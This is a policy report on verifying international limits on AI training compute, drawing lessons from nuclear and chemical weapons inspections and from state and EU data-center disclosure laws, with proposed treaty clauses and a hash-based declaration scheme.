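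China's silos broke no treaty limit, but their discovery shows what people without access to secret intelligence can find. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) explains that Hans Kristensen, a colleague of Korda's, used a short video from Chinese state media to locate a missile training area. Inflatable domes there protected new silos from the weather and hid them from satellites, but they also made silo fields much easier to recognize. Researchers searched for similar domes elsewhere and, within about a month, found three more fields with room for 320 silos.

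Analysts can work even faster at a site they already watch. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how researchers tracked work on an underground hall near Natanz by using software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images. They dated the start of construction to a two-week period in August and September 2020, and first described the project to reporters that December.

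These later cases suggest that the delay has fallen from years to months for sites that are distinctive or close to a known one. They are weaker evidence for data centers that look like warehouses, and the table cannot include sites that nobody has found.

### Protecting satellites and exchanging data

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first arms treaties, the SALT I agreements of 1972, without inspections, because Soviet negotiators regarded inspectors as spies. Each side relied on its own monitoring systems, mainly satellites, which the treaties called "national technical means". Each also promised not to interfere with the other side's systems or deliberately hide weapons from them, which ruled out jamming a satellite or putting nets over mobile missiles.

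Later treaties kept this rule. The chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, recalled it as one of the earliest and easiest points to settle. Part of its appeal is that neither side has to let anyone in.

The rule has an important gap. The SALT agreements did not require either side to change its normal construction practices, so a factory could keep its roof. China's domes would have been hard to judge under such a rule, because China could have said they were there to keep out the desert weather.

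Vague wording also caused trouble. SALT II, which the United States never ratified, included a loose promise not to hide data from missile tests, and the Soviet Union kept encoding its test signals. START I, signed in 1991, specifically banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and storing the data in capsules that fell to the ground, but allowed 11 exceptions a year.

Starting with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides also exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. They updated the lists regularly and checked them with 10 to 28 inspections a year. The inspectors visited only declared sites, so the two sides relied on satellites and spies to find hidden ones.

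Detailed declarations help even when the other side may be lying. If Russia reported the number of missiles at each base, one inspection could expose a false figure, whereas an inspector would have to know about many bases to disprove a false total for the whole country. In an example from Baker, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents said the barite was for filtering acid.

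A declaration that lists the chips in each data hall gives inspectors more to check than a national total does, but it also gives a rival government a list of targets for spying or attack. The United States and Russia accepted that risk for their missile bases. This is a strong precedent for disclosing data centers, especially since most of their locations are already public.

### The end of New START

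Inspections and data exchanges under New START stopped before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

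That period ended in August without a replacement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but such a statement does not restore inspections.

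An AI agreement modeled on New START could fail in the same way. Satellites would still work if a party stopped cooperating, but they reveal much less about chips than about missile silos.

### Access to undeclared places after Iraq

The discovery of Iraq's program led governments to give the IAEA more power. In the 1990s they negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to the agency's ordinary inspection agreements. Countries that accept it must declare more, including factories that make enrichment equipment but handle no uranium. Inspectors can visit the additional sites with 24 hours' notice.

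The protocol also lets inspectors ask to enter almost any other place in the country. At first they can only take environmental samples, for instance by wiping a cloth over a surface to pick up particles of uranium. If the samples don't resolve the question, the inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors. A government that says it cannot give access has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at a neighboring location or in some other way.

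In Iran, inspectors used this access to take samples at three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. At least some of those visits followed tips from other governments, so even with the new powers, inspectors still depended on intelligence agencies.

Baker finds no known major failure of the system in countries that have accepted the protocol, but calls the system nearly untested against secret weapons work. Few countries that planned to cheat would volunteer for the protocol, so the lack of known major failures may only mean that the protocol deters cheating or that countries planning to cheat don't accept it.

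The IAEA is also slow to rule out secret facilities. In 2021, 132 countries had both the ordinary agreement and the protocol in force, and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared nuclear activities. It makes no such assessment for countries without the protocol. It can demand a "special inspection" in those countries but rarely does, and it never demanded one in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

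### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse it outright. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), calls this the convention's most significant feature.

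As of July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organization still trains for these inspections, but many of its 193 members have not made the arrangements a rapid visit would need. Fifty-one had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the team could use.

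Governments probably hold back from requesting inspections because one that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return, and because the accuser might have to reveal how it got its information. Members have instead asked the OPCW for less confrontational missions, including some in Britain, Germany and Ukraine.

Syria would have been an obvious case for a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues for one after a 2018 gas attack in Douma killed about 43 people. The OPCW had already concluded that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, but Bashar al-Assad's government did not resolve the OPCW's questions.

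The search went much better after Assad fell in December 2024. In January 2026, the new authorities cooperated with a visit to a military base with undeclared items, some of which might qualify as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). In May, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria then added the missing facilities and weapons to its declaration. Even so, 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions were still open at the end of June, as the Syrian human rights group SNHR notes.

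Inspectors had therefore known for years that the declaration was incomplete but could not fill in the gaps. Verifiers of an AI agreement could be in the same position if chip sales showed that 100,000 chips were missing but no government was willing to demand a visit.

### Managed access, step by step

A challenge inspection could expose secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the convention provides for managed access, under which the host can shield those secrets as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. Its rules set out these steps:

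1. **Request.** A member names the site and the suspected violation. The OPCW's governing council can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention.
2. **Notice.** The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
3. **Securing the site.** The host must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. The two sides can argue for up to 72 more hours about where the site's boundary lies. Meanwhile, inspectors can film the exits and check vehicles as they leave, although private cars are exempt.
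4. **Entry.** The team must get inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country. It negotiates with the host over which rooms to enter and which instruments to use.
5. **Shielding.** The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose only some of the rooms.
6. **Alternatives.** If the host withholds access to something, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way.
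7. **Report.** The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The team reports what it found and how far the host cooperated, and the council considers whether there was a violation.

The host could thus have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. It could not remove a large data center's chips unnoticed in that time, since moving the roughly 680 racks in one Abilene building would take a convoy of trucks. But two eight-chip servers, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, might fit in a private car. The host would also have plenty of time to erase data.

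The convention also protects company secrets after the visit. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, the OPCW may collect only what it needs, and the host can mark information as confidential. The IAEA has similar rules, and in 1998 it reported no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970.

### What inspectors can still conclude

With a test that shows only whether a nerve agent is present, chemical inspectors can answer their main question without learning a company's recipes or what else its plant makes. New START inspectors could similarly count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design, because the host put a soft cover over the front of the missile.

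An AI inspector could likewise count chips with the screens covered. The chemical weapons rules work less well for checking what the chips are doing, because they let the host log off the computers that an AI inspector would need to examine. An AI agreement would need a substitute, such as rerunning some of the work on a secure cluster.

Limiting the number of rooms inspectors can enter lowers their chance of finding a violation. Suppose a campus has 20 data halls, like the one planned at Ajman, and inspectors can choose five. If one hall contains undeclared chips, they have a 25% chance of finding them. If four halls do, the chance is 72%. A host that wanted to hide something small could therefore offer this kind of access with little risk.

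If the host withholds too much, inspectors can report that they could not verify compliance. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council without proof that it is making a bomb. In practice, it usually waits for clear evidence of a serious violation, so a country can often cooperate poorly without being reported.

Inspectors can also be sure of what is at a site only while they are there, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out. The IAEA deals with this by setting the time between visits according to how quickly a country could turn each material into a bomb, typically one, three or twelve months. The same reasoning for AI gives:

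longest gap between visits = FLOP limit ÷ useful operations per second at the site

Under the assumptions used earlier, inspectors would need to visit a site with 100,000 H100s at least every 146 days to verify a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, every day and a half for a limit of 10²⁵, and every three and a half hours for a limit of 10²⁴. Occasional visits might therefore be enough for the loosest proposed limits, provided that inspectors could determine at each visit what the chips had done since the last one. The strictest limits would require continuous monitoring at any large site.

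### How far the comparison holds for data centers

Baker concludes that the main foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large training runs could become no harder than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. This depends on developing secure, affordable ways to check chips while protecting secrets, and on setting up an initial inspection system that governments can expand later.

AI compute is easier to verify than nuclear material in some ways. Far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine or process uranium. Large data centers are also harder to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling, whereas Iraq could hide much of its program in ordinary-looking buildings. Baker estimates that data center inspections would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, far less than the price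 of one large AI campus.

The biggest disadvantage in verifying compute agreements is that computing leaves no material traces. Uranium particles can reveal undeclared nuclear work at a site long after its owner has cleared it out, as they did in Iran. An empty data hall might still have its cables and chillers, but swipe samples from it would not show which model someone had trained there.

Data centers are also mostly legal. Countries seldom have a peaceful reason to hide an enrichment plant, so finding an undeclared one is strong evidence of a violation. The front companies at Natanz were suspicious for the same reason. Meta, though, used shell companies in Wisconsin for an ordinary commercial project. Where such secrecy is normal, it is weak evidence of cheating, and a government can hide a violation among legitimate projects.

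Both the IAEA and the OPCW inspect private companies, so private ownership need not prevent inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered some of their own civilian plants for inspection. The United States and China might have to make similar offers to the smaller parties to an AI agreement. But governments also protect their own sites. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention itself does not allow.

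How quickly verifiers find a hidden site may matter most. American analysts took two to two and a half years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was still years from operating. A company can build a large data center in about 18 months, and 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in another five. If verifiers took as long to find the data center as analysts took to find the radar, the run would already be over. If they found it in about four months, as happened with the Chinese silo field that was exposed fastest, it would still be under construction.

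Even the strongest nuclear verification systems may be too slow for AI. Russia had been developing a banned missile for about five years before the United States accused it of breaking the 1987 missile treaty. Baker tentatively considers that detection adequate, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles another five years later. A forbidden AI model could cause harm much sooner, and its owner could copy it as soon as training ended.

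There may also be more undiscovered AI violations than nuclear ones. Baker doubts that many nuclear weapons programs remain undiscovered, partly because a weapon deters only if others know about it. A government could benefit from an AI model, for instance in research or hacking, without ever revealing that it existed.

Baker's advice to start with a limited system and expand it fits the history of nuclear inspections. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and gained wider access to undeclared sites only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. But this expansion took about four decades, and each country still had to accept the Additional Protocol separately. An AI agreement could not wait that long, so its inspectors would need the authority to visit undeclared sites from the start, or a way to gain it without every member's approval.

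## Designing disclosure rules that verifiers can use

Governments can make companies disclose their data centers without waiting for an AI agreement. Some American states and the European Union already do, mostly to keep residents' electricity bills down and protect their water supplies. How much such a rule helps a verifier depends on what companies have to report, who receives the reports, when they arrive and how large a site must be for the rule to apply.

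### What to report, to whom and when

| Fact | Verification task it helps | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and owner | Finding undeclared sites | The public | Before construction |
| Power capacity | Estimating how many chips a site can run | The home government and treaty partners | Before construction, and when the power comes on |
| Type and number of chips | Estimating compute and tracing chip sales | Treaty partners | Before chips start running, and when they leave |
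| Tenant | Establishing who uses the chips | The home government and treaty partners | Whenever the lease changes |
| Energy used | Checking whether a site is running | The home government and treaty partners | Every few months at least |

The case for publication is strongest for data center locations. If the list of sites is public, residents and rival companies can report a large data center that is missing from it, whereas only officials can check a confidential list. Publishing chip counts is harder to justify because they are much less useful to neighbors and very useful to competitors.

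The first report should be due before construction starts. Otherwise, a government could build most of a site before it had to report it, as Iran did at Natanz. Yearly reports would also be too slow for large sites, because a 300 MW site could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 11 weeks, or four such runs in a year.

Existing size thresholds vary widely. This table shows what a site just below three of them could do, under the assumptions used earlier.

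| Threshold | H100s | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, Delaware's NDA law | 62,500 | 8 months | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 25 MW, the Texas audit | 15,600 | 2.6 years | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 0.5 MW of IT power, the EU's reporting scheme | 500 | 80 years | 10 months | 29 days |

The 25 MW threshold would be low enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, unless a developer cheated by splitting a training run among several sites. Even the EU's threshold is too high for the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

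Some rules don't use megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, which reviews 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, found that some places define data centers by floor area and others by water or electricity use. Floor area is a poor measure for a verifier because a small building can hold thousands of chips.

### State bans on nondisclosure agreements

Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new data center bills in state legislatures and Congress over 12 months. Legislators in more than a dozen states proposed to ban or limit NDAs between developers and governments. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, reports that only Delaware's bill had cleared the legislature by late August and attributes the failures partly to opposition from business groups.

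The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that would keep the public from learning about data centers able to use 100 MW or more. It passed the Senate 20–0 and the House 37–3 in June (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). The governor has signed it, according to *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), a list of Delaware bills updated in September. The television station WBOC reported that the bill as introduced would make such agreements "void and unenforceable".

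Delaware appears to be the only state that bans NDAs in data center approvals as of early December 2026. In October, the New Jersey Senate passed a bill to enact a similar ban, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026), but the bill still needs the Assembly's approval and the governor's signature. Florida's new data center law makes companies pay their own utility costs but does not ban NDAs with state agencies, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026).

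North Dakota's Senate rejected a ban in September (Beach, 2026, *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*) by a vote of 15 to 32 (FastDemocracy, 2026). The bill covered industrial projects as well as data centers, and Governor Kelly Armstrong objected that it would put the state-owned Bank of North Dakota in an awkward position. Under the bill, the bank could promise confidentiality to a farm seeking a loan, but not to an ethanol plant. *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (News From The States, 2026) describes an amendment meant to fix this by exempting information that state law already treats as confidential.

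That exemption would solve the bank's problem, but it could keep power and water figures secret wherever a state counts them as trade secrets. A Wisconsin bill had a similar exemption, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). A narrower exemption could protect prices and equipment designs but not a site's location, owner or megawatts.

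A ban also has to cover the organizations that sign the NDAs. In Beaver Dam, the city's development corporation signed the one for Meta's data center, and a law limited to municipalities might not have applied to it. A Minnesota bill described by the Minnesota House of Representatives uses a much broader definition that includes school districts, port authorities and economic development authorities. The bill would also require them to disclose any NDA they have signed, so a searcher would at least know where to start asking questions.

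Some local governments have written their own rules on NDAs. Pima County, which had signed Amazon's NDA for Project Blue, now requires a 90-day "sunshine period" before any vote on a project. When the period begins, all NDAs expire and the project's details become public, according to the AI Now Institute's *NDAs*. Big Rapids Township in Michigan has barred its officials and employees from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

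These bans mainly give verifiers earlier warning of new sites. They reveal little about what a finished site contains, because officials can release only what developers have told them, and the bans do not affect private agreements with tenants or contractors.

### Laws that require energy and water reports

Local officials and utilities also often can't check whether a data center's owner has kept its promises. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that they lacked standard reports on each facility to compare with the figures in its permits.

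New Jersey has gone furthest toward filling this gap. Under a law signed in August 2026, operators must report to the state utilities board twice a year. Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, lists the contents: total energy, energy for cooling and for IT equipment, peak daily water use, water sources and backup power. The IT figure is the most valuable to a verifier because it converts directly into power:

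average IT power = IT energy reported ÷ hours in the period

If a site reported 657 gigawatt-hours for six months (4,380 hours), its computers drew an average of 150 MW. Data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity, so this one could probably supply 188 to 250 MW. The reports would also help verifiers tell whether a site is running, without the thermal camera that SynMax needed at Vineland, New Jersey.

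California's rules apply earlier. Under laws signed in September, developers of proposed data centers must tell local governments and water suppliers how much water they expect to use, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). These estimates could give a verifier a rough idea of a site's size before construction, unless the site uses closed-loop cooling. Pennsylvania's governor has announced an order that makes disclosure a condition of certain tax incentives, so a developer with something to hide could avoid disclosure by declining them.

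The European Union's scheme covers many more sites. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power have had to report their installed power, floor area, and energy and water use to a European database. They must also identify the owner and location, but they don't have to report how many AI chips they have. The EU keeps each site's figures confidential and publishes national totals.

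An EU government could use the individual reports to find sites missing from a treaty register. A foreign verifier could only compare a country's published total with the sum of its declared sites, and a hidden 20 MW site would be too small to notice in that comparison. The scheme also exempts data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection, which are the sites where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

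In 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects energy statistics, announced pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. A national survey could show how much electricity data centers use in each region, and therefore where unexplained demand deserves a closer look. Whether it could help identify individual sites depends on the confidentiality rules. In its long-running survey of commercial buildings, the EIA makes a legal promise to use the answers only for statistical purposes. If it made the same promise to data center companies, it could not give their answers to treaty inspectors. To allow that sharing, Congress would have to write a different rule before the national survey began.

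### Clauses for an AI agreement

The MIRI draft already includes a register of the chips that owners declare, but Scher and colleagues would also have intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared chips.

A confidential register could still be useful, but an agreement would have to settle who can read it. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. If only those two could see the entry for each site, smaller countries would have to trust them. Giving every party access would let more governments spot omissions, but more could also leak the entries.

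Companies' NDAs would need an exception for reports under the agreement. Under a workable clause, nothing in a contract would limit what a person may tell the national authority or the agreement's inspectors. The clause should also remove any duty to warn the company first, like the one in Pima County's NDA with Amazon, because a company that is cheating could use the warning to erase data. Existing contracts would lack the clause, so the law implementing the agreement would have to override them.

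An agreement could also copy the SALT treaties' ban on deliberate concealment. But that ban's exception for normal construction practices would be a large loophole for data centers. Amazon's standard design already hides the cooling fans, and the fabric around xAI's turbines could pass for an ordinary construction fence. A better clause would list what parties must leave visible, such as cooling equipment, generators and substations, and require notice of any temporary cover. Where a normal design hides the cooling equipment, the owner could declare the cooling capacity and let inspectors check it.

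### The case against disclosure

A public list of data centers could help someone attack them. But Amazon doesn't publish its data centers' addresses, and that gave little protection to the ones in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that drone strikes damaged in March 2026. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has for years published the location, owner and capacity of nearly every American power plant above 1 MW, although power plants are obvious targets too. A rule for data centers could make the same details public but withhold the layout of power lines and cooling pipes, which would help an attacker more than the address.

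The danger is harder to dismiss under an AI agreement, because the members themselves might attack a site. The MIRI draft lists sanctions and visa bans as enforcement measures, but it would also have the coalition "disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A government might therefore hesitate to give its rivals a list of its data centers.

Spies could also use a register. Scher and colleagues count the risk that verification could leak sensitive information as a drawback of their plan. If an entry named the tenant and the chips, a foreign agency that read it would know which building to break into to steal a valuable model. Identifying tenants by code number and keeping the key in a separate system could reduce this risk, though inspectors would eventually need both the register and the key.

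The commercial objection to disclosure is mostly about timing. Adam Weaver, who co-leads the data center practice at the law firm Pillsbury, argues that developers need confidentiality while they negotiate (Pillsbury 2026). That is a reason to delay publication or file the information confidentially, but it doesn't justify withholding a site's megawatts from a regulator.

The strongest objection is that disclosure would be one-sided. Foreigners can already learn far more about American sites than about most Chinese ones, and a new American law requiring chip counts to be published would widen that gap with no Chinese disclosure in return. The United States could avoid this by collecting the information confidentially now and exchanging it only under an agreement. The two countries could then exchange their lists a few sites at a time, and each could check the first entries against its own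 satellite images before handing over more.

Cryptography offers a way to declare a site without immediately revealing it. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a scheme of this kind for nuclear weapons in 2019. For data centers, a simple version could work like this:

1. Each government divides its territory into map squares and writes an entry for every square, including the empty ones.
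2. It adds a long random number to each entry and computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry.
3. It gives the other parties the hashes but keeps the entries.
4. A party that finds a suspicious building asks for the entry for that square.
5. The host hands over the entry and its random number, and the other party recomputes the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the entry since the declaration.

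A rival would then get entries only for the squares it asked about, so the declaration would not serve as a list of targets. If the entry for a square with a large data center were empty, the host would have broken its duty to declare. However, the scheme wouldn't help find a hidden site, and the parties would have to limit the number of requests so that nobody could ask for the whole map.

### One 300 MW site under different rules

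Suppose a developer starts talks with a county in January 2027 about a 300 MW data center. The county votes on the project and announces it in March 2028, construction starts in April, and the chips start running in October 2029.

With an NDA and no disclosure rule, a researcher would probably learn about the project in March 2028. A rival state could start watching the construction in April, and by mid-2029 it could estimate the IT power from the cooling equipment. If the true figure were 188 MW, the estimate would probably be between 134 and 263 MW. Even if the state knew the exact power, it could not tell whether the site had about 90,000 H100-equivalents, using Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or 230,000, using Nvidia's B200s and B300s. Only the first would be legal under Aguirre's cap of about 100,000 H100s.

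The table shows what each rule would add.

| Rule | Home regulator | Rival state | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA ban like Delaware's | Little | The same records as the researcher | Perhaps the company and its plans from early 2027, if officials have them in writing |
| Sunshine period like Pima County's | Little | The same records as the researcher | The details known to the county, in December 2027 |
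| Six-monthly reports like New Jersey's | Energy used by the computers, from spring 2030 | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes the reports | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes the reports |
| Confidential yearly reports like the EU's | Installed IT power, and energy use for late 2029, in May 2030 | A national total | A national total |
| Treaty register like the MIRI draft's | Type and number of chips, by January 2030 | The same, if parties can read each other's entries | Nothing |
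| The same register, with notice before construction | Location and planned power by April 2028, and chips by January 2030 | The same, if parties can read each other's entries | Nothing |

The NDA ban and the sunshine period would help the researcher most. The ban would save up to 14 months and the sunshine period about three. They would help a rival state with good satellites less, and neither would reveal the chips. Only the treaty registers would show whether the site exceeded Aguirre's cap.

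Even a register updated every 90 days could list chips too late. An owner with 187,000 H100s at the site could start a 10²⁷ FLOP run on the day it opened and finish 12 days before having to report the chips. The agreement should require owners to declare chips before switching them on. This would add little delay, because chips typically go into service about three months after they are sold.
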